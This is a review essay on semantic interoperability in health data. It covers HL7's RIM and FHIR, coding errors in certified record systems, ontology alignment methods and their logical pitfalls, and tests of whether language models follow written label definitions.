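In 1996 HL7 decided to derive its future messages from a single information model for all of healthcare, the Reference Information Model (RIM). The RIM sorts everything into a few basic classes. The glucose measurement is an Act, the person is an Entity, being a patient is a Role, and being the subject of the measurement is a Participation. If every message used these classes in the same way, hospitals would no longer need to negotiate each connection.

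Smith and Ceusters (2006), in *HL7 RIM*, argued that the RIM was incoherent because it confused things in the world with records of them. It defined an Act as a record of something done or planned, but its examples were things people do, such as surgery and medication. It defined a LivingSubject as an organism, such as a person or a dog, but the only two states it allowed were "normal" and "nullified", and "nullified" applied to a record entry created in error. "Stopping a medication" meant both taking the patient off the drug and changing the status of a record, although a nurse can change the record while the drip is still running.

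Gunther Schadow, one of the RIM's developers, replied in *Schadow Response* that readers should put "information about" before every class name. An Act is then information about an act, and most of the contradictions disappear. He conceded that the model had rough edges and that some of the reasons behind it survived only in "oral tradition". This supports the critics, because a programmer who has only the documentation cannot know the unwritten rule. The RIM's designers and implementers could therefore attach different concepts to "Act", even though the standard was meant to prevent such mismatches.

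Another defender, Mead Walker, doubted that the distinction mattered in practice. In an exchange that Smith published on HL7 Watch as *Is there a difference between a person and a door?* (2006), Walker wrote that one can see that a man has a moustache by looking at him or at his photograph. Smith answered that a patient's blood pressure lasts and varies through the day, while a reading is an event that depends on the cuff and whether the patient was sitting.

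The critics' best practical argument is that messages can leave it unclear how many tumours a patient has. If a patient's file holds three messages that each report a tumour in the left lung, they may describe one tumour seen three times or three different tumours. Patients have identity numbers that connect the messages about them, but tumours almost never do. Schadow's reading doesn't settle the count, because three pieces of information about tumours can still concern one tumour or three.

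The dispute did not end in agreement. In *What do Identifiers in HL7 Identify?* (Ceusters and Smith, 2009), the critics reported that a published rebuttal blamed the inconsistencies on HL7's reliance on volunteers, whose work it could not coordinate, and offered no arguments against their specific claims. The critics are a party to the dispute, so their account may not do the rebuttal justice. They also found that a later edition of the RIM still stated that "there is no distinction between an activity and its documentation".

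Few organisations adopted version 3 for messages, but logical incoherence was probably not the main reason. The reasons Grieve gives in Health Intersections' *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011) mostly concern cost and complexity. HL7 had to do all the modelling in advance because later changes were too expensive, and the resulting models were too large to use without a big programme and highly skilled insiders. HL7 also tried to make its standards consistent, although most of the inconsistency came from healthcare itself. Version 3 worked well for those who adopted all of it, but most users of a general standard have not chosen it themselves and will not invest that much.

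Grieve also published the opposite case, in *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011). Several national health programmes needed more than version 2 could offer, and they made version 3 work. Version 3 also produced the Clinical Document Architecture, a format for whole documents such as discharge summaries. The format became very successful, though Grieve thought it might have done so in spite of the model behind it.

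### FHIR and the four strengths of binding

Grieve proposed a replacement in *Letter to RFH Readers* (2011). The proposal borrowed from simple web software, included a working specification for laboratory reports, and grew into FHIR. FHIR is built from small "resources", such as Patient, Observation and MedicationRequest, which refer to one another. The glucose result is an Observation that points to a Patient.

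A FHIR resource leaves many choices open, and a country, hospital group or project narrows them in a "profile", which can make an optional field compulsory or restrict its codes. A "binding" specifies which codes may fill a field, and FHIR has four binding strengths, all of which appear in a single Observation.

| Strength | What the sender must do | Field in an Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Use a code from the list | status ("final") |
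| Extensible | Use a code from the list if one fits, and otherwise another code or text | interpretation ("H") |
| Preferred | Use the list if possible, though any code is allowed | category ("laboratory") |
| Example | Nothing, since the list only illustrates what belongs in the field | code (which test it was) |

The base standard restricts the status of a result most and the choice of test code least. A laboratory can send "GLU" instead of the LOINC code 2345-7 and still conform. The US Core profiles, which apply FHIR to American healthcare, make the binding for laboratory tests extensible, which means an American laboratory has to use a LOINC code if one fits.

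Even a strict binding controls only which label the sender chooses. A wrong code would still satisfy HL7's rule for required bindings in US Core, as long as it is on the list. An extensible binding also relies on the sender's judgement. If the list contains "high" and the laboratory wants to report "slightly high", one technician may decide that "high" fits and another may add a new code.

According to *FHIRconnect* (2025), FHIR's standard resources cover about 65% of the information that users need. The rest often requires extensions, most of them defined for a particular project. *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement* cites a review of 125 FHIR guides that found too little reuse of one another's work. FHIR has thus brought back some of version 2's local variation. Its advantage over version 2 is that users publish their profiles and extensions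 in a form that programs can read. A receiver can look up what an unfamiliar field is for if the sender has published the definition.

### When the field and the code overlap

Vocabularies and record structures developed separately, and some facts fit in either. For example, "family history of breast cancer" can be recorded with a single SNOMED CT code for the whole phrase, or with the code for breast cancer and a record field that identifies the person the statement is about.

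| | Person in the subject field | Code | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The patient | Family history of breast cancer | A relative of the patient had breast cancer |
| B | The patient's mother | Breast cancer | The patient's mother had breast cancer |
| C | The patient's mother | Family history of breast cancer | A relative of the patient's mother had breast cancer |

Records A and B can describe the same family, although only B identifies the relative. A program that searches for the family-history code will miss B. A program that searches for breast cancer and ignores the subject field will find B and count the patient as having the disease. Record C is the most troublesome. The sender may have meant that the mother had cancer and put "family history" in both places to be safe, but taken literally, the record means that another relative had it.

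HL7's TermInfo project wrote a guide to such overlaps for people who use SNOMED CT in version 3 messages and documents. The guide covers the fields whose meaning a SNOMED CT expression can also carry, including the subject, negation and whether an act is planned or done. For each, it gives rules on whether to use the field or the code and how the two must fit together if a record uses both. In the American version of the clinical document, the family history section follows the pattern of record B, with the relative in one place and the disease in another. FHIR's separate FamilyMemberHistory resource does the same.

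Such rules help only if people follow them. Heymans, McKennirey and Phillips (2011) observed in *Semantic validation of the use of SNOMED CT in HL7 clinical documents* that gaps remained in how to use the RIM and SNOMED CT together. Ceusters and Smith found that one of HL7's own example messages coded observations inconsistently. One observation had the SNOMED CT code for "protein measurement", a procedure, and another had the code for "finding of organism growth", a result.

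The problem extends beyond family history. In a 2013 lecture, *How Ontologies can Improve Semantic Interoperability in Health Care*, Schulz showed three ways to record a suspected heart failure caused by ischaemic heart disease. One form had a single code for the whole statement. Another had separate fields for the diagnosis, its status and its cause. In a third, the user started with "organ failure" and then specified the organ. Schulz translated all three into one formal language, so a single query found them all. He left open whether the designers of record systems would do this work, which requires skill in formal logic.

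Such records can differ without any concept mismatch, as with the two ways of coding an ex-smoker. But if the receiver reads the code without its field, the effect is the same as a mismatch.

### What happened in certified systems

Between 2011 and 2014, the United States paid hospitals and doctors to install certified record systems. From 2014, the systems had to produce clinical documents in an HL7 format called C-CDA. For *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014) collected 91 sample documents from 21 products, 17 of which were certified by the end of the study. They inspected one document from each product by hand and recorded 615 errors and variations, or about 29 per document.

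| Problem | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional data included or left out | 161 | Only one sample recorded the patient's position during a blood pressure reading |
| Wrong or missing codes | 142 | The code was for penicillin, but the text beside it read "codeine" |
| Wrong or variable structure | 110 | A vaccine appeared among the test results |
| Incorrect data | 97 | A dose read "40 mg" where the drug code called for a number of tablets |
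| Same fact in different forms | 52 | "Every day" appeared in hours in one sample and in days in another |
| Poor links between data and text | 45 | The coded entry gave the reaction, a cough, but not the cause, aspirin |
| Other | 8 | |

A doctor reading the document would see "codeine", while a program that checks prescriptions would act on the penicillin code. An AI agent that read both the text and the code might notice the conflict, but only if it compared them.

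The total of 615 mixes violations of the standard with differences the standard allowed. Many of the differences, such as the 12 ways of writing a telephone number, were harmless to people. The researchers also counted each problem only once per type of data in a document, so the figure does not measure how much of the data was wrong.

The official validator, which mainly checks structure, found no errors in ten of the 21 documents. A second tool scored the documents on how they used codes and units. The scores averaged 63% and ranged from 23% to 100%. The two sets of results were uncorrelated (R² was below 0.01), so a buyer could not tell from a pass on the official test how well a product used its codes. Several vendors told the researchers that they had concentrated on passing validation, and almost all complained that they had too few examples to follow.

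In D'Amore and colleagues' study, each vendor invented its own fictional patients, so some of the variation may come from differences between the patients. The researchers also did not observe any product importing another's document, so they could not see which problems would cause a failure. They expected real exchanges to go worse. *Interoperability Progress and Remaining Data Quality Barriers of Certified Health Information Technologies* (2018) later examined documents from 52 products certified to a newer version of C-CDA. It found progress and remaining barriers, and again recommended checks that go beyond structure.

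Manufacturers of laboratory instruments publish lists that recommend a LOINC code for each test, so that every laboratory with the same instrument can use the same code. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared three manufacturers' lists with the codes in use at five American medical centres. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%).

The rate ranged from 18% to 54% across centres. The fifth centre had 29 matches but no reported count of mismatches, which the total treats as zero. Without that centre, the overall rate is 45%. Some of the mismatched codes may have been close in meaning, or may have suited a laboratory's specimen better than the manufacturer's suggestion. The researchers still concluded that providing the lists was not enough.

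A slide from the FDA, the American regulator of medicines and devices, uses this result to put the "actual integrity" of data at 59% after the first transfer, from the laboratory instrument to the laboratory's computer. It also gives a range of 22% to 68% for a single transfer between record systems, based on another study. "Integrity" is a strong word for the first figure, since a laboratory can choose a different code without changing the test result.

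Evidence on FHIR is more encouraging but less direct. *Extensive Conformance Testing and Validation of FHIR* describes automated tests of several FHIR servers. Most conformed to the standard, though some behaved differently from their published descriptions. *Data quality and timeliness analysis for post-vaccination adverse event cases* checked FHIR records for 283 patients and found that they met most of the requirements relevant to monitoring vaccines. Neither result shows that two hospitals would code the same patient in the same way.

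### Proposals for AI agents

US health authorities expect AI agents to use the existing standards. Their guidance page *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* describes version 2, C-CDA and FHIR as the core "language" of health data exchange. It suggests adding, on top of FHIR, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside tools and data. An agent would then request a patient's glucose results through a tool that searches FHIR records. For work involving several agents, the page mentions Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents find one another and share tasks.

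The guidance leaves the choices that affect meaning to implementers, who have to decide which resources, profiles, code lists and vocabularies an agent may use, and whether it may change records or only read them. For example, they might let an agent propose an order but require a person to approve it. Two hospitals could follow all of the guidance and still give their agents different code lists.

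*Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI* (2025), by HL7's chief AI officer, Daniel Vreeman, describes an HL7 project called AI Transparency on FHIR. The project is developing ways to mark data that AI has influenced and to record the model, its sources and how people were involved. If one agent entered "high risk" in a patient's record and another misread it, these details would help an investigator trace the label's origin, but they would not alert the second agent to its mistake. Vreeman also expects HL7 to need precise descriptions of what AI tools do and their expected inputs and outputs, and to explore how MCP and A2A could work with FHIR.

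Agents will still have to handle local variation. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) notes that two sites can record the same clinical fact in different resources, fields or codes, and fill optional fields inconsistently. An agent that searches for the code 2345-7 at a hospital that stores glucose as "GLU" will find nothing, and might report that the patient has never had the test. Ionescu, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Interoperability in Healthcare*, propose that language models suggest matches between different sites' fields and codes, with medical ontologies limiting the possible matches and healthcare staff checking them.

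## Ontology alignment: translating between vocabularies

Matching one site's codes to another's is a form of ontology alignment. An alignment is a list of correspondences between the concepts of two vocabularies or ontologies. Each side keeps its own terms, but someone has to work out how the terms relate.

### Correspondences and how to score them

In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025) write a correspondence as ⟨e₁, e₂, r, c⟩, where e₁ and e₂ are concepts from the two ontologies, r is the relation between them, and c is a confidence, usually between 0 and 1. The relation is typically "equivalent" (≡), "narrower" (⊑) or "broader" (⊒). Some researchers also use "disjoint", meaning that nothing falls under both concepts.

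Suppose a hospital uses the word "patient" for a person registered to receive care, and a research database uses it for a person receiving care now. Health-RI's *Method Overview* notes that the word can have either meaning. The database calls anyone who is registered a "registrant", and the hospital calls a registered person whose care has ended a "former patient". An expert writes down the correct relations between the terms, and a program that relies mostly on names proposes its own.

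| Hospital | Database | Correct relation | Program's proposal | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | registrant | equivalent | none | |
| patient | patient | broader | equivalent | 0.99 |
| inpatient | admitted patient | equivalent | equivalent | 0.80 |
| former patient | patient | disjoint | narrower | 0.70 |

Precision is the share of proposed correspondences that are correct, and recall is the share of correct correspondences that the program proposed. The program got one of its three proposals right, so its precision is 1/3. It found one of the four correct correspondences, so its recall is 1/4. The F-score combines the two:

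F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.29. A more lenient scorer might ignore the relation and check only whether the program paired the right concepts. Precision would then be 1, recall 3/4 and the F-score 0.86, but the program would still treat the hospital's former patients as people receiving care. Keeping only proposals with a confidence of at least 0.9 would make the result worse, because the only one left is wrong.

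Researchers have compared matching programs every year since 2004 in the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI). *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its tests count only equivalences. That leaves out much of what a translator needs. In a test on one pair of product catalogues, the reference alignment has 329 equivalences and more than 55,000 pairs of concepts that merely overlap. For tests like this one, OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* describes a score that gives partial credit based on how far the proposed and correct alignments cover the same narrower concepts.

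Confidence values are often uninformative too. In a test on ontologies about academic conferences, five of the seven programs gave every correspondence a confidence of 1.

### How a matching program works

Comparing every concept in one large ontology with every concept in another is slow. SNOMED CT and the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI) had about 305,000 and 79,000 concepts in 2009, which makes 24 billion possible pairs. Programs therefore begin with a quick search for likely matches, then examine those more closely. A typical program has five steps.

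To compare names, an alignment program removes differences in capitals, punctuation and word endings, and looks up synonyms. This is enough to pair "alveolus epithelium" in an ontology of mouse anatomy with "Alveolar_Epithelium" in a human one. In the OAEI's anatomy test, matching identical names alone gave a precision of 0.997 but a recall of only 0.622. Identical-name matching misses pairs such as "Myocardium" and "Cardiac Muscle Tissue", which are the same muscle.

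**Comparing neighbours** can settle cases in which names mislead, because if two concepts match, their parents, children and other related concepts should tend to match as well. A large medical resource had matched both "Upper extremity" and "Arm" in NCI to both "Upper limb" and "Arm" in the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA). Anatomists use "arm" for the part above the elbow, so two of the four matches should be removed. Researchers used the neighbours to calculate a confidence of only 0.06 for the match between "Upper extremity" and "Arm", and removed it.

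Some programs match concepts by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces for names or definitions. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. This method can match concepts whose names have no words in common, but it also matches concepts that are related without being the same. BioSTransMatch, which paired each concept with the one whose embedding was most similar, provided the similarity was above a threshold, had F-scores of 0.25 to 0.65 on the OAEI's five main biomedical tasks. LogMapLt, a simple program that works mainly from names, scored higher on all five.

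**Filter.** The program drops weak candidates and usually keeps only the best match for each concept. It may send doubtful pairs to a person or a language model.

**Repair.** The program checks whether the remaining correspondences contradict the two ontologies, and removes or weakens some of them if they do.

### What language models have added

Lushnei and colleagues added a language model to LogMap, an established matching program, and used it only for pairs of terms that LogMap couldn't classify with confidence. They gave the model the two names, a broader category for each and any synonyms, and asked whether the names meant the same thing. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the correct pairs on average and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. LogMap's own decisions on these pairs were little better than chance.

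Asking the commercial models a thousand questions cost between one and four cents, and the whole study cost less than $50. Gemini 2.5 Flash could judge all 2,578 doubtful pairs in the largest task for less than ten cents.

Across nine tasks, average precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851, but recall fell slightly, so the F-score rose only from 0.737 to 0.749. The gain is small partly because the model checks only the pairs that LogMap finds, so it can remove wrong matches but can't add missing ones. On most tasks it did about as well as a simulated expert who answers one question in five wrongly. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that on the anatomy test, a perfect expert raised LogMap's F-score from 0.880 to 0.912, but one who was wrong a fifth of the time raised it only to 0.881.

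For a wider comparison, the table gives the OAEI's 2025 F-scores on biomedical ontologies for programs that had no correct examples to learn from.

| Task | LogMapLt | LogMap | LogMap with a language model | Agent-OM | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases (NCI and the Disease Ontology) | 0.725 | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.753 | LogMap-Bio, 0.908 |
| Rare and genetic diseases | 0.397 | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.375 | LogMap-Bio, 0.715 |
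| Body parts (SNOMED CT and FMA) | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.682 | no result | BERTMap, 0.790 |
| Drugs (SNOMED CT and NCI) | 0.748 | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.446 | LogMap with a language model |
| Tumours (SNOMED CT and NCI) | 0.670 | 0.736 | 0.782 | 0.211 | LogMap with a language model |

The language model improved LogMap on every task, by 0.015 to 0.046, but increased its running time on the anatomy test from 8 seconds to 500. LogMap-Bio, which has no language model and uses other medical ontologies as intermediaries, did slightly better on average. Agent-OM gives language models more of the work, having them carry out the matching as agents. It came second on the anatomy test with 0.920 but did worse than LogMap on all four biomedical tasks it entered.

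Medicine seems to be harder for these methods than general knowledge. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) reports on EasyEA, which combines embeddings with a language model. EasyEA's first suggestion was right for 81% and 95% of items in two general collections, but for only 52% when it matched SNOMED CT to MeSH, the vocabulary libraries use to index medical articles. SNOMED CT is more detailed than MeSH, so one concept often has several valid matches.

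Newer models would probably score higher, but a program can also lose points for correspondences that a different reference alignment would accept. *Performance assessment of ontology matching systems for FAIR data* compared two reference alignments between NCI and SNOMED CT. One had 19,309 correspondences and the other 16,290, with 10,195 in common. Scoring the first as a program's output, with the second as the answer key, would give an F-score of 0.57. The same comparison for SNOMED CT and an ontology of rare diseases would give 0.28.

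People who write alignments by hand also disagree. In a study by Vikström and colleagues, two coders chose the same SNOMED CT concept for 77% of all disease categories, but for only 23% of those that describe contacts with the health service. One such category was "Person consulting for explanation of investigation findings", which does not specify whether the person is a patient.

### Why plausible correspondences can contradict one another

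Each correspondence in an alignment can look right even when the alignment as a whole is logically inconsistent. The best-known demonstration concerns the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), an expert-checked resource that gives concepts from many medical vocabularies a shared identifier if they have the same meaning. In *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2011) treated each shared identifier as a claim of equivalence and deduced the consequences.

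One of their examples concerns lymphokines, proteins that immune cells release as signals. It combines two correspondences with three statements from the ontologies:

- UMLS: FMA's "Lymphokine" ≡ NCI's "Therapeutic lymphokine"
- UMLS: FMA's "Protein" ≡ NCI's "Protein"
- FMA: every lymphokine is a protein
- NCI: every therapeutic lymphokine is a pharmacologic substance
- NCI: nothing is both a pharmacologic substance and a protein

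The first three statements imply that a therapeutic lymphokine is a protein, while the last two imply that it is not. Nothing can meet both conditions, so both lymphokine concepts become empty, or "unsatisfiable" in logic. A reviewer who looked at either correspondence alone could easily approve it.

Changing the first correspondence to "broader", so that therapeutic lymphokines are one kind of lymphokine, would only partly help. FMA's concept could have members again, but NCI's would stay empty, because a therapeutic lymphokine would still be both a drug and a protein, and no drug is allowed to be a protein. That rule is doubtful, since insulin is both.

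The effect was large across the three pairs of ontologies that Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues tested. No concept was empty before they combined them.

| | FMA and NCI | FMA and SNOMED CT | SNOMED CT and NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondences in UMLS | 3,024 | 9,072 | 19,622 |
| Concepts that became empty | 5,015 | 16,764 | 76,025 |
| Correspondences removed in repair | 570 (19%) | 4,077 (45%) | 13,358 (68%) |
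| Concepts still empty afterwards | 2 | 44 | 0 |

In the last column, about a fifth of all the concepts in the two ontologies became empty. One error can empty many concepts because every concept narrower than an empty one is also empty.

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues also looked for a less obvious fault, in which an alignment adds new relations within one of the ontologies it connects. For example, UMLS matched both "Joint" and "Set of joints" in FMA to "Joint structure" in SNOMED CT. If both matches are equivalences, a single joint is equivalent to a set of joints, a relation that FMA does not contain. The researchers call the rule that an alignment should not add such relations the conservativity principle.

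Their repair program looked for conflicting correspondences, gave each a confidence based on its neighbours, and removed the set with the lowest total confidence that would resolve every conflict. The researchers describe this as "rather aggressive". They had not yet asked medical experts how many of the discarded correspondences were right, but the program removed two-thirds of a curated alignment, so it probably discarded many good ones.

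Correct correspondences can still produce a contradiction. FMA and NCI both have concepts for the lung, the chest cavity and the visceral pleura, the membrane that covers the lung, and the matches between them are clearly correct. But NCI places the pleura in the lung and also allows pleural tissue only in the chest cavity, while FMA classifies the lung as a material object and the cavity as an immaterial space. Together, the two ontologies put the pleura somewhere that is both material and immaterial. Removing the contradiction requires changing one of the ontologies.

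Weakening a correspondence can preserve information that deleting it would lose. Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, tried this on two British data standards, one for defence and security and the other for buildings and infrastructure. An expert had paired 13 of their concepts and properties as close matches. Treating all 13 as equivalences left 100 concepts unable to have any members, including "Witness" and "Accused". The usual consistency check found nothing wrong, because it tests only whether some possible world fits all the rules, and a world without witnesses does.

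Rovai traced all 100 to a single correspondence, which pointed to a concept that an error in the second standard had already made empty. Redirecting the correspondence to that concept's parent brought the number to zero. Rovai's program then tested each of the other correspondences in both directions and kept the directions that did no harm. Eight of the 13 remained equivalences, and the other five became one-way links. Where a direction failed, the program recorded a counterexample that a person could examine.

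In the same study, the two standards use the word "event" for different concepts. In the first, an event takes time and has participants, while in the second it is an instant with no duration. Two versions of LogMap and two language models all accepted the pair as a match. Of 12 test pairs, one language model judged only six correctly and the other only seven.

Logic can expose such errors only if they break rules in the ontologies. Suppose the policy agent's and the execution agent's ontologies each described "high-risk" only as a kind of payment. An alignment that marked the two concepts as equivalent would pass every check described here, even though the agents disagree on four payments in ten.

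### Pairwise maps and hubs

If every pair of systems needs its own alignment, twenty systems need 190, and the number grows as quickly as the number of local agreements in HL7's version 2. If every system instead maps its terms to one central vocabulary, called a hub, twenty alignments are enough. When one system revises its vocabulary, its staff then have to update one alignment instead of 19.

UMLS is a hub that by 2021 held about 4.4 million concepts from 218 vocabularies, according to *The Unified Medical Language System at 30 Years*. Linking every pair of those vocabularies directly would take 23,653 alignments.

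A hub loses any distinction it does not make itself. "Joint" and "Set of joints" have the same UMLS identifier, so a record that passes through UMLS can start as one and end as the other. A hub could avoid this by making every distinction that any of its members makes, but Health-RI, which is building a hub for Dutch health data, expects such a model to become too large to manage. It plans to add concepts gradually, starting with those that several standards use and that people often misunderstand.

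Relations also combine poorly through a hub unless they are equivalences. Suppose one clinic maps "inpatient" to the hub's "patient" as a narrower concept, and another clinic maps "outpatient" the same way. The hub then doesn't show how the two concepts relate. They are disjoint, but two clinics that both meant "inpatient" could have made the same entries. Health-RI treats such inexact links as a sign that the hub may need another concept.

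Somebody also has to keep the maps current. *The Representational Challenge of Integration and Interoperability in Transformed Health Ecosystems* describes a project in the Italian region of Liguria that collected laboratory data on people with HIV. Each laboratory had its own terms, and the project mapped them to LOINC. The mapping took laboratory staff and informatics specialists a great deal of time, and it soon went out of date.

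### Prescriptions and allergies across two departments

The US Department of Defense treats serving soldiers, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) treats them after they leave, so the same person can have records in both. The *Health IT Strategic Framework*, a government plan from 2004, describes an interface between the two departments' data stores. The interface was to start with outpatient prescriptions, allergies and basic patient details, and was due to work in both directions in real time by the end of the 2005 fiscal year.

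The data had to be "computable", meaning that programs could act on it. A doctor can read "allergic to penicillin" in a scanned letter, but prescribing software can give a warning only if it recognises the allergy. For the VA's software to do so, the Defense Department's code for the allergy has to be translated into a VA code with the same meaning.

Omar Bouhaddou and colleagues described in 2008 how the departments kept their own vocabularies and translated through standard ones, using RxNorm for drugs and both UMLS and SNOMED CT for allergies.

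With this arrangement, a code has to pass through two maps, and it is lost if either map has no entry for it. If each department's map covered 80% of allergy entries, for example, and the gaps were independent, only 64% would get through (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64).

An entry that fails to translate can still reach a doctor as text, but it cannot trigger an automatic warning. A near match can cause missed or unnecessary warnings. Suppose one department records an allergy to "sulfa drugs" and the closest available concept is sulfamethoxazole, which is only one of them. The receiving software would warn about that drug but not the others. If the closest concept were "antibiotics", it would warn far too often, and doctors might start to ignore it. For safety checks, a visible translation failure may be better than an inexact match that nobody notices.

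*Electronic Health Records* (July 2008), a report by GAO, the auditor for the US Congress, said that the departments were sharing more information but had more work to do. A new law required them to develop systems with full interoperability, which GAO defines as the ability to use the data they exchange.

### Agents that build their own alignments

All these alignments exist before the systems exchange a message. Researchers on multi-agent systems have also designed agents that work out correspondences themselves when they need them.

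In ANEMONE, a design from the 2000s by Jurriaan van Diggelen and colleagues, two agents start with a small shared vocabulary and extend it only when a message requires a concept that it lacks, so they never align parts of their ontologies that they don't need to discuss. The sender first tries to define the new concept in shared terms. If that is not enough, it gives examples for the receiver to learn from. The process works only if the agents can identify which words they share. A language model tends to treat every ordinary English word as shared, so a word like "high-risk" would not trigger the process even if two models used it differently.

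Loredana Laera and colleagues had agents argue about correspondences that a matching program had already proposed. Each correspondence comes with reasons for and against it, such as similar names or different parent concepts. Each agent ranks the kinds of reason by its own priorities, and the agents adopt the correspondences that survive both agents' objections. For "patient", one agent might point to the identical names and the other to the fact that only the hospital's concept includes people whose care has ended. The procedure finds an alignment that both agents can accept, but not necessarily a correct one, because the agents can't object to a difference in scope that neither knows about.

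Jérôme Euzenat and colleagues studied agents that start with a faulty alignment and correct it when communication fails. In their simulations, one agent uses a correspondence to classify an object, and the other checks the result against its own ontology. If the result conflicts with that ontology, the agents remove or weaken the correspondence. After many rounds, the agents communicated successfully, although their alignments could still be incomplete. The same group later showed formally that the repair rules are correct but do not find every correspondence.

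The payment agents, for example, would start by assuming that their concepts of "high-risk" are equivalent. When both judge payment 4, only the policy agent calls it high-risk, so its concept cannot be equivalent to or narrower than the execution agent's. It could still be broader, and this weaker relation is the correct one. If the agents compared verdicts on payments drawn at random from the ten, they would have a 60% chance of missing the mismatch after one payment and about an 8% chance after five. In their actual work, however, the execution agent reports only the payments it flags. The policy agent agrees with all of those, so the agents would never see a disagreement that prompts them to repair the alignment.

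These methods were designed for agents with explicit ontologies, which are written lists of concepts and the relations between them. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) explains that such agents remained mostly in research prototypes because large groups found it hard to agree on ontologies and adding machine-readable meaning to data by hand was expensive. Language models avoid much of this work by learning meanings from text, but their concepts are then not written down in a form that a matching program could compare.

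A developer could ask each model to write out an ontology and then align the ontologies, but a model may not apply a term as its own ontology describes. The natural latents theorem guarantees at most that a translation exists, so the agents may still fail to find it. Using failed cases to repair an alignment is the easiest of these methods to adapt, because a language model can judge a payment without an ontology.

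## Whether written definitions change how a model uses a term

The simplest way to give two language models the same concept is to put the same written definition in both prompts. This works only if the models follow the definition, and an ordinary accuracy test can't show whether they do. If a prompt defines "high-risk" as "likely to cause serious loss" and the model flags a payment made with a stolen card, it may have applied the definition or used the concept it learned in training, since both lead to the same answer.

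### Swapping the definitions

Researchers can test whether a model follows written definitions or relies on the usual meanings of the labels by swapping the definitions of two labels. For example, a prompt for screening payments might define "high-risk" as "an ordinary payment that needs no review" and "routine" as "a payment likely to cause serious loss". A model that follows the definitions will then label a payment made with a stolen card "routine", while one that relies on the usual meanings will still label it "high-risk".

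Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, proposed this test for political scientists who use models to sort news reports. These researchers write codebooks that define each category and give rules for applying it. Different projects can define the same word differently. One American project counts a rally in support of a politician as a protest, while an established scheme for coding political events does not. A model that uses the same definition of "protest" regardless of the codebook will misclassify such rallies under one of the two.

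Mishra, Gupta and colleagues published a larger audit, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, in November 2026. They shuffled the definitions in the codebooks for three collections of political texts so that every label had a wrong one. They did this in ten different ways, and each time had Mistral-7B, a small open model, label 1,000 texts from each collection.

| Collection | Labels | Followed the new definition | Kept the original meaning | Chose another label | No valid answer |
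|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of US protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Mistral-7B did no better than chance on the protest reports, where picking randomly among the eight labels would match the new definition 12.5% of the time. The swapped definitions did affect its answers on the violence reports, but mostly by causing confusion. With label names and no definitions, the model had an F-score of 0.44 on these reports. If it had ignored the swapped definitions, it should have kept the original meaning in very roughly 44% of cases, but it did so in only 21%.

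Llama-3.3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters, did somewhat better. It followed the new definition for 24.5% of the protest reports, 24.5% of the violence reports and none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original meaning in 45% to 57% of cases. This check used only 200 texts per collection and one rearrangement.

A model may be right to reject a swapped codebook, because the codebook looks like a mistake. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the definitions of the labels contradicted their names, it detected the inconsistency and declined to answer. Declining may be the best outcome for an agent that enforces a policy. Mistral-7B nearly always gave an answer, so its operator would have had no warning.

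### Fuller codebooks and reordered ones

Definitions help much more when they agree with the labels. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on news reports in which one party does something to another. The models had to choose among 15 labels, and the codebook draws some fine distinctions between them. For example, an activist's announcement of a hunger strike is labeled "threaten", carrying it out is labeled "protest", and ending it after negotiations is labeled "yield".

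The four models' mean macro-F1 (the average of the F-scores for the separate labels) was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with a fuller codebook that added examples and rules for difficult cases. For example, one rule counted peacekeepers sent to help as "aid" and not as "mobilize". Most of the gain came from fine distinctions like this. When the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, the fuller codebook raised the score from 0.893 to 0.914. An older specialised system with hand-written rules still did better on the 15 labels, scoring 0.824.

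He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the fuller codebook without changing the definitions. This changed 21.2% of the models' answers on 312 reports. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. With the shorter codebook, reversal changed 25.5% of answers. Two agents with the same model and definitions could therefore be about equally accurate yet disagree on a fifth of their cases because their developers listed the entries in a different order.

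When He and colleagues swapped the definitions, the models scored only 0.06 to 0.19 against the new meanings. But the prompts still used the original label names in their instructions and in some of the definitions, so part of the failure may come from contradictory prompts.

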